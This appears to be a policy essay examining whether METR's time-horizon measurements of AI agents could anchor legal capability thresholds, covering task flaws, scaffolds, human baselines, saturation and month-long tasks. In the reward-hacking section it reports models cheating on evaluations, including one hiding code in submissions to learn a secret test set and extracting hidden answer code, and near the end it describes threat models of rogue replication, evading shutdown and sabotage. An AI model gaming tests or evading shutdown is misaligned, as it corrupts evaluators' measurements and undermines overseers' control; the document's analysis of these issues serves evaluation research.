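METR found the seven flawed tasks by reading through failed runs of an earlier version of the model. Some relied on tools that the agent did not have, and others had ambiguous instructions. METR calls this procedure highly biased because it covered only failures, so a flawed task that was too easy to pass would have stayed in. Removing the tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed, but both moved closer to any fixed threshold. A regulator should review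 passed and failed runs alike, and decide which tasks to drop before seeing how a particular model's result would change.

Even removing sound tasks can change a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The statistical method can also change the measured horizon. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

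Reward hacking is harder to deal with. METR's GPT-5-based monitor flagged 27 of 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them as cheating. Those 14 were only 4% of the runs, but marking them as failures cut the horizon by about an hour.

The effect was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out the contents of a secret test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.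 METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, is sensible for research but awkward for a law. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so the rule can make a capable model look weak. A developer close to a threshold would benefit if its model cheated more. Counting cheating as success is no better, since it credits the model with work it hasn't done. Finding and exploiting a weakness in the test software does show some skill, but that should be measured in a cybersecurity assessment.

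The best remedy is probably to fix the test and rerun it. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task instructions affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may help. If too many attempts still involve cheating, the regulator should treat the horizon as unknown. The law would then need a default, and the cautious choice is to assume the model has crossed the threshold until better evidence is available.

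### Scaffolds and budgets

The lowest figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came from running it with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, instead of METR's usual scaffold. The model's horizon was more than two and a half times as long with METR's scaffold, though the comparison is rough because METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks. METR suspects that Codex suits slightly different ways of working from those its tasks require.

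Kwa and colleagues used a basic scaffold, Modular, for most of their models. The model proposes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. With a more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, the model first suggests a plan, then six commands, three based on the plan and three that are not. The model scores each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. Kwa and colleagues warn that this kind of preparation can make a very large difference to results. Two of their models received two to three weeks of an engineer's time, and the rest received minor adjustments at most, so they regard their horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

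If a law let the developer choose the scaffold, a developer that wanted a low score could pick one poorly suited to the tasks. Requiring the best possible scaffold wouldn't work either, because nobody can prove that a scaffold is the best. A workable rule would require a stated amount of effort to improve several scaffolds, including the one the developer sells or uses itself, and then count the highest horizon among them. The highest horizon would also reflect the danger, since a determined user will look for software that gets the most out of the model.

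An evaluator must also limit how many tokens (short pieces of words) a model may read and write. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens for each attempt, the highest budget METR had set up to then, partly because its scaffold used more tokens per action with this model. The extra tokens improved the model's results, but only modestly beyond five million. A larger budget would probably not have changed the result much with that scaffold.

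Spending the money differently might still improve results after a plateau like this. Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of successful runs with the cost of paying a software engineer $143.61 an hour. More than 80% of these runs cost less than a tenth as much as the engineer. For an eight-hour task, a tenth of the engineer's pay is about $115, so a user could pay for several more attempts and still save money. A law could set the budget in proportion to this human cost, for example by allowing as much spending on the model as the expert would earn.

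### Repeated attempts

Extra attempts raise the success rate less than they would if attempts were independent, because GPT-5 never passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon. It had mixed results on another third and always passed the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its overall success rate is 50% with one attempt per task and about 67% with ten. Ten independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would give 99.9%.

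However, "never" here means only that the model failed in every one of a handful of runs. A model with a 5% chance of succeeding at a task will fail six times in a row about 74% of the time, yet in 100 attempts it is almost certain to succeed at least once. An attacker with enough money and a quick way of checking results could therefore do things that appear impossible in METR's data. Fogelson and colleagues describe research in which success kept rising with the number of attempts, but more and more slowly. The explanation they cite, which fits GPT-5's record, is that some questions are much harder than others, so each new attempt mostly fails on the questions still unsolved.

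An imaginary agent constructed by METR gives a rough indication of how far selection among many attempts could raise a horizon. On each task, it does as well as the best real agent METR had tested. Its 50% horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the flawed tasks, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The imaginary agent's figures are too high for any real system with one attempt per task, because METR picked the luckiest agent for each task after the results were known, and some successes may have involved cheating. They are more relevant to a user who can run several models and keep whichever answer works. A threshold for misuse by such a user should count a task as passed if any of a fixed number of attempts succeeds, provided the user could recognise the success without the evaluator's answer key.

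## Whose working time sets the scale?

Every model's time horizon also depends on which people METR timed and the rules they worked under.

### The people METR timed

Most of METR's contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. Kwa and colleagues think the contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. But in a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

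On the HCAST tasks, which make up most of the suite's longer work, contractors used the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid them a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other contractors. METR's own employees did the very short SWAA tasks in a special web application, because the ordinary set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each measurement, too much for a two-second task.

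Under the pay scheme, a contractor who expected to fail could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon for the contractors the same way as for models and got about an hour and a half, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because many people seem to have failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or an interruption.

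Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so part of a ten-minute rating has little to do with how hard the task is. This may be one reason Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take people two to 30 minutes.

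### Newcomers and insiders

A two-hour task in METR's suite takes two hours for a capable newcomer, not for someone who already knows the project. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and maintainers, the staff who look after the code, took on some real repairs from one of METR's own software projects.

| Repair | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
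| Fix a plotting step that stopped with an error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical routine | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, and the result still needed changes | about 5.5 |
| Second half of a two-part request | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version | 14 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 |

Three models from 2024 did about as well on these repairs as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. None of them fully succeeded at adding the comments in about 30 runs. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, whereas the models knew the tools but got lost in the larger body of code.

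The ratios in the table probably don't apply to long tasks. In all four cases the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer, whether the repair took the maintainer five minutes or 20. The extra time seems to have gone into first learning the project rather than into working more slowly throughout. A comparison with SWE-bench Verified also suggests this. That benchmark consists of real software repairs, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes, more than eight times the typical value for that group. On two repairs estimated at one to four hours, they took only about a tenth longer than the typical value.

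Six repairs from one benchmark and four from METR's own project are little evidence. Larger projects also take longer to learn, and Kwa and colleagues note that new employees often need weeks before they contribute much. The gap on a 40-hour task could therefore be anywhere from a few per cent to several-fold, and nobody seems to have measured it.

Whose working time to use depends on the harm. Someone who breaks into an unfamiliar computer system has to learn how it works first, so a newcomer's hours are a reasonable measure of that job. In AI research, the people a model might replace already know their company's code, so a time horizon measured in newcomers' hours would overstate how much of their work the model can do.

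### From several attempts to one duration

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically has about four attempts per task, and people's times differ a lot. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) treated each successful time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and found that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true length. On the same assumptions, the geometric mean of four successful attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time.

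METR chose the geometric mean because the times are spread roughly symmetrically on a scale of ratios, and because it predicts models' success better than the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. The arithmetic mean would make the durations about 25% longer. If s is the spread of the natural logarithms of people's times and n is the number of successful attempts, the arithmetic mean should exceed the geometric mean by a factor of about

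e^((s²/2)(1 − 1/n))

METR estimates s at 0.78, so four attempts give a factor of 1.26, which agrees with METR's figure. The arithmetic mean is the better guide to what an employer would pay for many such tasks, and the geometric mean is closer to the time a typical worker needs.

Leaving out failed attempts has a larger effect. Suppose two people finish a task in three and five hours, while two others give up after six and eight. METR would rate the task at 3.9 hours, the geometric mean of three and five. But the two who gave up would have needed longer than they spent. Even if they had succeeded at the moment they stopped, the geometric mean of all four times would be 5.2 hours.

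METR had a good reason to leave the failures out. If someone stops after six hours because they are bored or lack the right training, that time is little evidence of how long a suitable person would need. Kwa and colleagues accept that leaving out failures makes task lengths too short where people failed for reasons that would also trouble a model, such as having to guess. They are least confident about the longest tasks, where failures were most common.

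The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the contractors' failures differently. It fits one curve to the contractors' success rates and another to a model's, then finds the task length where the curves cross. Below that length, the model is more reliable than the contractors. This crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period.

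Much of that difference could come from geometry. With METR's formula for both curves, the crossing point t* is

log₂ t* = (β_m log₂ h_m − β_p log₂ h_p) / (β_m − β_p)

where h_m and β_m are the model's horizon and slope, and h_p and β_p are those of people. If the model's slope is 0.6 and people's is 0.4, each doubling of the model's horizon makes the crossing point eight times as long (three doublings). The closer the two slopes are, the faster the crossing point moves, and parallel curves never cross. Comparing models with what people really achieve is an attractive idea for a law. But this version depends on the contractors' success rate on long tasks, which METR's pay scheme lowered.

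Many tasks have no usable human time. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of its 228 tasks, or about 66, because it had no valid measurement or too few successes. METR found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, judging by tasks that had both an estimate and successful attempts. Some estimates are plainly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data put the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten.

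Estimated durations are more common among the long tasks, which is one reason Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The long tasks also matter most for a threshold of many hours.

Random errors tend to inflate the top of the scale, because tasks whose recorded durations are too high are more likely to end up among the longest. METR tried to correct for this by adding increasing amounts of artificial noise to the durations, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This suggested that the leading models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Capping all durations at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

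### Why the trend survives errors that a threshold can't

ErnestScribbler's LessWrong reanalysis of November 29, 2026 carried the uncertainty from the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the estimated durations through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% and the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%.

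If failed attempts counted, a model with a measured horizon of eight hours would have one of 10.2 to 11.8 hours, which would put it over a ten-hour threshold. METR's correction for noise would lower the horizon. The two corrections would nearly cancel if applied one after the other, but they come from separate analyses and the noise correction is very uncertain. A law that adopted METR's durations would also adopt its decisions on failed attempts and noise.

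ErnestScribbler used the spread between individual people to calculate a possible error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The error would be that large if METR's contractors, as a group, differed from the intended reference person as much as individual workers differ from each other. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours for the best public models; if this error applied, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

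The trend survives this kind of error because a constant factor affects every model equally. METR's formula depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the task's duration, so if every duration is too long by a factor c, every horizon is too long by c as well. On a logarithmic scale,

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

Changing every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues give an example with OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, horizons would reach one working month 4.8 years after o1's release. If the true horizons were all half as long, this would take 0.6 years longer, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

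Errors in the task durations can put a model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. A model measured at 50 hours is above a 40-hour threshold, but if the durations are twice as long as they should be, its true horizon is 25 hours and the law should not yet apply. The regulator can't avoid this error by comparing the model with other models, because the inflated durations raise their measured horizons too but leave the threshold at 40 hours.

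An error that grows with task length changes the trend. Suppose METR's durations are right up to one hour, but its 16-hour tasks would really take a newcomer eight hours. Between two seconds and 16 hours, the scale would contain 14.8 doublings instead of the true 13.8, so the long-run doubling time would be only 7% longer than measured. Between one hour and 16 hours, however, the scale would contain four doublings instead of the true three, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.8 months. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks had no human baselines.

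SWE-bench Verified may be a real example. METR's contractors took much longer than its time estimates on easy repairs and about as long as estimated on harder ones. Kwa and colleagues used those estimates to calculate time horizons. Claude 3 Opus, the weaker model, had a horizon of 50 seconds, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes, compared with 39. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the estimates may not explain the whole gap.

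The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for would also grow with task length. If stronger contractors did the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary contractor would need, and horizons have grown faster than METR's figures indicate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Even a well-measured past trend does not determine how the trend will continue. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to METR's results. The models fit almost equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

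### Experts who work with AI

METR's suite combines tasks with different rules on AI tools for the human participants. On the HCAST tasks, METR did not allow AI tools and excluded attempts in which contractors had used them. On RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour research problems, it did allow them. Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores, which a model has to match to pass.

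This inconsistency was minor when AI tools were weak. Now many engineers use AI agents every day, so "the time a skilled professional needs" could mean time with AI tools or without them, and the two could be very different. If AI tools halve the time experts need for every task, a 40-hour task becomes a 20-hour task on a scale of assisted hours, and every model's horizon is half as long.

The difference would also grow as the tools improve. Suppose that horizons in unassisted hours double every 3.6 months, while the speed-up that experts get from AI doubles every year. Horizons in assisted hours would double only every 5.1 months. In the extreme case, a model can do the whole 40-hour task by itself, and the task would count as 20 minutes because the expert needs only that long to write the instructions and check the result. A law that let the reference person use the latest AI could therefore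 miss the ability it was meant to detect.

Timing experts without any AI tools keeps the scale stable and is consistent with the HCAST times METR already has. But this rule will become harder to apply to new tasks, because engineers who have worked with AI for years may be slow without it. New tasks would then look longer than old ones of the same difficulty. The rule would also have to define what counts as AI, since a search engine or code editor may have a language model built in.

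A rule could instead allow the expert only the tools in common use at a fixed date, such as the end of 2024. Someone would then have to keep those tools running. Kwa and colleagues had to substitute similar models for the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI no longer offered access to them. A regulator would do better to choose a model with open weights and store a copy.

Of these options, an expert without AI seems best for a threshold meant to last, as long as most of the durations are already on record. The fixed-year version is a reasonable substitute once unassisted experts become hard to find, but the regulator would have to retime some old tasks under the new conditions to learn how the two scales relate.

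### Durations inferred from models

Timing people is expensive, especially on very long tasks, so some researchers have looked for a way to do without it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, predict how long a task takes people from which models succeed at it. They combined METR's 170 original tasks with four other benchmarks and fitted a standard formula from the theory of examinations:

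P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. All three are estimated from the models' passes and failures, without using human times. The resulting difficulties have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues compared them with the human durations of METR's tasks. They found that b rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), with each extra point of difficulty corresponding to 2.26 times as much human time. They could then assign hours to tasks that nobody had been timed on.

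Liu and colleagues checked BRIDGE's predictions against Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems with records of how long it took for someone to first solve each one. About 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time. When the researchers asked two leading language models to estimate the times from the task descriptions, the models consistently guessed too high. BRIDGE also did better than the language models on SWE-bench Verified. Using BRIDGE, the researchers estimated that horizons double about every six months, which is close to METR's first estimate.

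These results are good enough to make BRIDGE useful for research, but the Cybench test left out every task that no model had solved, and such tasks don't yield reliable difficulty estimates. A regulator would most want to rate those tasks, because a threshold somewhat above current abilities needs tasks that models can't do yet. The agreement with METR's trend is also only partly independent, since BRIDGE uses the times of METR's contractors to convert difficulty into hours. If those times are wrong for long tasks, BRIDGE's estimates will be wrong too.

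A scale derived from models creates a deeper problem for a law about models. If people can do a visual computer task in two minutes, but models fail at it as often as at a one-hour programming task, BRIDGE would rate it at about an hour. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Much of that gap would disappear on BRIDGE's scale, because it gives each model a single ability and therefore a single horizon for all fields.

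Training could distort the scale as well. If developers train their models on a certain kind of 20-hour cyberattack until most of them succeed, a newly fitted scale might rate the attack at two hours. The models would have gained a dangerous ability, but completing the attack would count for less. A regulator could prevent this by fixing each task's difficulty from the results of older models, but only for tasks that some of those models could do.

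BRIDGE is better suited to checking human durations than to replacing them. A regulator could compare its predictions with the recorded times and pay people to repeat the tasks where the two differ most. A good place to start would be an easy task rated at 18 hours whose harder version is rated at ten.

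## Can the scale reach tasks of weeks or months?

Thresholds for the most dangerous systems would probably be weeks or months of a skilled person's work. The longest tasks in the suite that METR used until November 2026 take people about 30 hours, and the best models could do many of them by February. To apply such thresholds, a regulator would need much longer tasks and a way to find out how long people take to do them.

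### How the test runs out

Saturation is easy to see on an ordinary test. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Scores can hardly go higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation appears as a wider confidence interval. To estimate the horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that a model mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Once a model passes many of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence for an upper limit on the estimate.

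METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this considerably narrowed the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Three weeks later, METR published its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, with an interval as wide as Opus 4.5's had been before the expansion.

| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Width in doublings |
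|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger suite | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger suite | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |

At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 13 months of progress. A regulator using a 40-hour threshold could not have told whether the model was already above it or almost three doublings below it.

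By Cotra's count, the larger suite had 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably, and failed only the other five on every run. Based on its 50% and 80% horizons (12 hours and about 1 hour 10 minutes), METR's curve implies a 37% chance of success even on a 30-hour task. The suite therefore had no tasks long enough for the curve to predict near-certain failure.

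Because there are so few long tasks, a single one can change the result a great deal. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon, then about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20 hours.

The interval also extends further above the estimate (2.5 doublings) than below it (1.2 doublings). Developers can therefore still use a saturated suite to show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not that it remains below a high one. They need to show the latter when they argue that a model is too weak to require stronger safeguards.

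METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the larger suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR stated on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. A legal threshold of one 40-hour working week would have been two and a half times that limit.

### Adding longer tasks

For the January suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human duration of another 53. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But only five of those 31 had measured human times, compared with six of the original 14, and METR used estimates for the rest.

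Most estimates of this kind are within a factor of four of the true length. If the errors in 26 estimates were independent, they would largely cancel, and the typical duration would probably be right to within about 30%. However, experts may share a tendency to underestimate or overestimate long jobs, and adding more estimated tasks wouldn't remove that error.

Changing the suite also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from about 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours, and lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35%. If the threshold had been three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it five months after its release without any change to the model. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall and worth the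 change in what it measures. That is reasonable for a research group, but a developer would have grounds to complain if a regulator changed suites without notice.

METR extended its task suite again in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that it added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and open-ended tasks on which models did worse. Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

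That figure is surprisingly low, because with a doubling time of 3.6 months, February's horizon of 12 hours should have grown to about 68 hours by November. One explanation is that the new tasks are harder for their length than the old ones. Another is that the February estimate was too high. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, at the bottom of the interval, the same growth would give 30 hours, which is close to what METR found. A regulator who extrapolated from the February estimate would have expected models to cross a 40-hour threshold in August, but on the new tasks they had not crossed it by late November.

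Forecasters face the same difficulty. In January Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. November's 27-hour result is much closer to the January forecast, but Cotra was predicting performance on tasks like those in the old suite, which METR could no longer use to measure horizons that long. Settling which forecast was better would require running the same models on both sets of tasks.

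### The cost of timing people

METR would need 3,200 hours of expert work to get two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human attempts in its original study. This would cost at least $160,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, or about $460,000 at the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues used for a software engineer. If half of the attempts fail, as often happens on METR's longer tasks, METR would need four attempts per task to get two successes, and the cost at the engineer's rate would exceed $900,000.

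For tasks of one working month (167 hours), two attempts at each of 50 tasks would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight working years. This would cost between $835,000 and $2.4 million, without allowing for failed attempts. A government could afford that, but finding the people may be harder. Lee doubts that METR could persuade many experienced programmers to spend several weeks on a test task, because many would have to leave their jobs.

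More money also wouldn't do much to shorten the time needed to prepare month-long tasks. Someone has to design and check the tasks, recruit experts and then wait at least a month for each attempt. If this takes six months, horizons will grow about threefold over that period at the current pace. A regulator who wanted the tasks ready before models could do half of them would have to start when the best horizon was about 53 hours.

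A plan that takes fewer hours would be to time people on a random sample of the long tasks and use the results to correct the experts' estimates for the others. Four attempts at each of ten month-long tasks would take about 6,700 hours. The results would show whether experts tend to misjudge how long such tasks take, but ten tasks would be too few to show whether they misjudge some kinds of work more than others.

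AI agents have also completed projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra points to a web browser, a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run) and a large game adapted to run on a different system. The results were imperfect but better than most people expected, and Cotra thinks agents already have horizons of over 100 hours on such work. However, these projects were unusually well specified, so they are weak evidence that agents could complete ordinary software projects of similar length.

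### Are equal steps on the scale equal gains?

A regulator who extends the scale from 30 to 160 hours has to assume that each doubling of human time keeps adding the same amount of difficulty. That assumption already fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 study found that difficulty barely increased.

They gave each task its own difficulty, inferred from which models solved it, and fitted a flexible curve f that converts human time into difficulty. In simplified form, their model is

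P(success) = σ(α − β f(log₂ t))

where α is the ability of the AI model, β is a slope that all models share, and t is the human duration of the task. METR's method amounts to assuming that f is a straight line. The researchers checked both versions on families of tasks that they had left out of the fitting. The flexible curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of the scores they calculated, mostly because it improved the estimates for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

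The flat stretch lies far below any likely threshold, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation should stay straight beyond 30 hours. Suppose a law has one threshold at 40 hours and another at 160, and that ability, measured as α/β, grows by r units a month. The time between the two crossings is

months = (f(log₂ 160) − f(log₂ 40)) / r

If f stays as straight as METR assumes, this is two doublings, or 7.2 months at the current pace. If f is only a quarter as steep in that range, models need 1.8 months, so the stricter duties would follow almost at once. If f is twice as steep, they need 14.4 months. A regulator can't tell which slope is right until it has tasks of that length and models that can do some of them.

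Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way that temperature does, where a rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase anywhere on the scale. If one person gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. The test measures how well people answer certain questions, which is only loosely related to how good they are at maths, so the scores can indicate who is better but not by how much.

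Taking a time horizon literally as an amount of ability leads to odd conclusions. In hours, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 30 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, lies roughly halfway between GPT-2 and GPT-5.4. Lewis suggests that the exponential growth comes from how people work. If d is a task's difficulty and a is a person's ability, the time they need is roughly

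time ∝ 10^(d − a)

So a task one unit harder takes ten times as long, and a less able person takes some fixed multiple of a more able person's time on every task. If a model's ability rose by the same amount each month, the length in hours of the tasks it could complete would grow exponentially. Lewis concedes that hours may instead be the right measure of ability, and that people's intuitions may compress large differences, much as eyes and ears compress differences in brightness and loudness.

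If Lewis's formula were exactly right, doublings would be equal steps even though hours are not. The flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that doublings aren't equal steps either, at least between two and 30 minutes. They also found that when they rescaled their estimates of the models' abilities, without converting them into hours, the results were, by a strange coincidence, almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line method. So that method may rank and space the models sensibly by their skill at the tasks but be wrong about how many hours of work that skill corresponds to.

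Adding longer tasks to an existing suite can also distort the measured trend. Long tasks can separate models more sharply than short ones because small differences in accuracy multiply with each step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, while a model with 95% accuracy per step completes it 60% of the time. METR's suite joins the very short SWAA tasks to the longer HCAST ones, and Lewis thinks that part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may have come from models moving from one set to the other. Education researchers have a similar problem when they combine tests for different school years into one scale. Depending on the method, the same children's learning can seem to speed up or slow down. Adding week-long tasks would create another join, just below the threshold a law might use.

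How much this matters depends on how the law uses the number. If a law imposes one set of duties at one threshold, the scale only has to order models correctly, so that regulators can tell whether a model is above or below it. Examiners likewise set pass marks without believing that each mark represents the same amount of knowledge. Distances along the scale also matter for forecasts of when models will cross a threshold, and for laws with several levels at equal intervals.

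A correct ordering is also not enough when the threshold lies beyond the longest test tasks. If the suite stops at 30 hours and the threshold is 160, the evaluator has to extend the curve, and the answer depends on the assumption that Lewis and Nguyen and Fithian question. The regulator can avoid this only by including tasks of about 160 hours.

### What is a month-long task?

Even with enough money and willing experts, it is hard to decide what a month-long test task should be. Lee notes that office work is often connected to other work and involves other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goals may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the work was done well. For example, a programmer who spends a month on a new payment system will probably show colleagues an early version and change the plan based on their feedback. A month-long test that leaves all this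 out isn't much like a month of ordinary work. If the test includes colleagues who give feedback, the result depends partly on them, so two models may face quite different tests.

Long tasks may also be collections of shorter ones, like the thousand one-hour mathematics problems that METR doesn't count as a thousand-hour task. Cotra thinks this is a matter of degree. Finding one bug is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work on a simple browser game is a little easier to divide. A month-long project is usually quite easy to divide, and people may even benefit from writing a plan and splitting it into parts. Almost nothing seems to be a single year-long task, except perhaps a mathematician's work on one hard conjecture.

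A colleague of Cotra's at METR has therefore proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead of how long one person would. Suppose a project takes W hours of work in total, and its longest chain of steps that have to follow one another takes L hours. A team of N people needs at least

max(L, W/N)

hours, plus whatever time they spend on coordination. For the thousand mathematics problems, W is 1,000 and L is one, so a thousand people need an hour. A 167-hour software project with a 40-hour chain takes at least 40 hours however many people join. For the mathematician, L is nearly as large as W.

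Team time is closer to what METR means by a long task, and using it would stop a developer or a regulator from making tasks look longer by bundling small jobs together. But timing teams would be even more expensive than timing individuals, and the result would depend on how well each team worked together. A threshold of one month would also be much harder to reach in team time, because many projects that take one person a month would no longer count as month-long.

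A model might be able to carry out month-long projects well before its measured horizon reaches a month. Cotra describes how agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size. Some would manage and divide the work, while others would do the parts and keep careful records. Agents are cheap enough to run, and patient enough, to write far more documentation than people would. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. It might still work for a surprisingly large share of software projects.

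This is a reason to put a threshold at one or two working weeks instead of a month. Tasks of 40 to 80 hours are less likely to be collections of separate jobs, and timing people on them costs a quarter to a half as much as timing them on month-long ones. For longer work, a regulator could give teams of agents a few realistic projects and have experts judge the results, including how the agents responded when the goals changed. That would be too few projects to estimate a time horizon, but they would show whether the agents could divide up a large job and combine the parts.

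## Does a longer time horizon mean a more dangerous model?

A threshold of one or two working weeks makes sense only if models become dangerous at roughly that point. METR made the clearest attempt to connect time horizons with harm in 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 and then GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It used time horizons to argue that neither these models nor the ones OpenAI was likely to build soon afterwards could pose two particular threats.

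### Two threats and a forecast

The first threat was that AI would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Governments and companies would then have very little time to prepare for each new generation of models.

The second threat, rogue replication, was that AI systems would get and keep the resources they need to run without people, and evade attempts to shut them down. METR thought that if models could do neither of these things, the risk of AI taking control from humanity was probably low, though there might be other routes. One is for a model to sabotage the work of the company that built it. METR considered sabotage for GPT-5 but left it out of the November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it had trouble deciding which kinds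 to include.

In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR concluded that further "incremental" development was unlikely to bring either threat, meaning an improvement no larger than that from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. METR later recognised that such a definition risks being circular, because it rules out large improvements in advance, so its November forecast covered a fixed period of six months.

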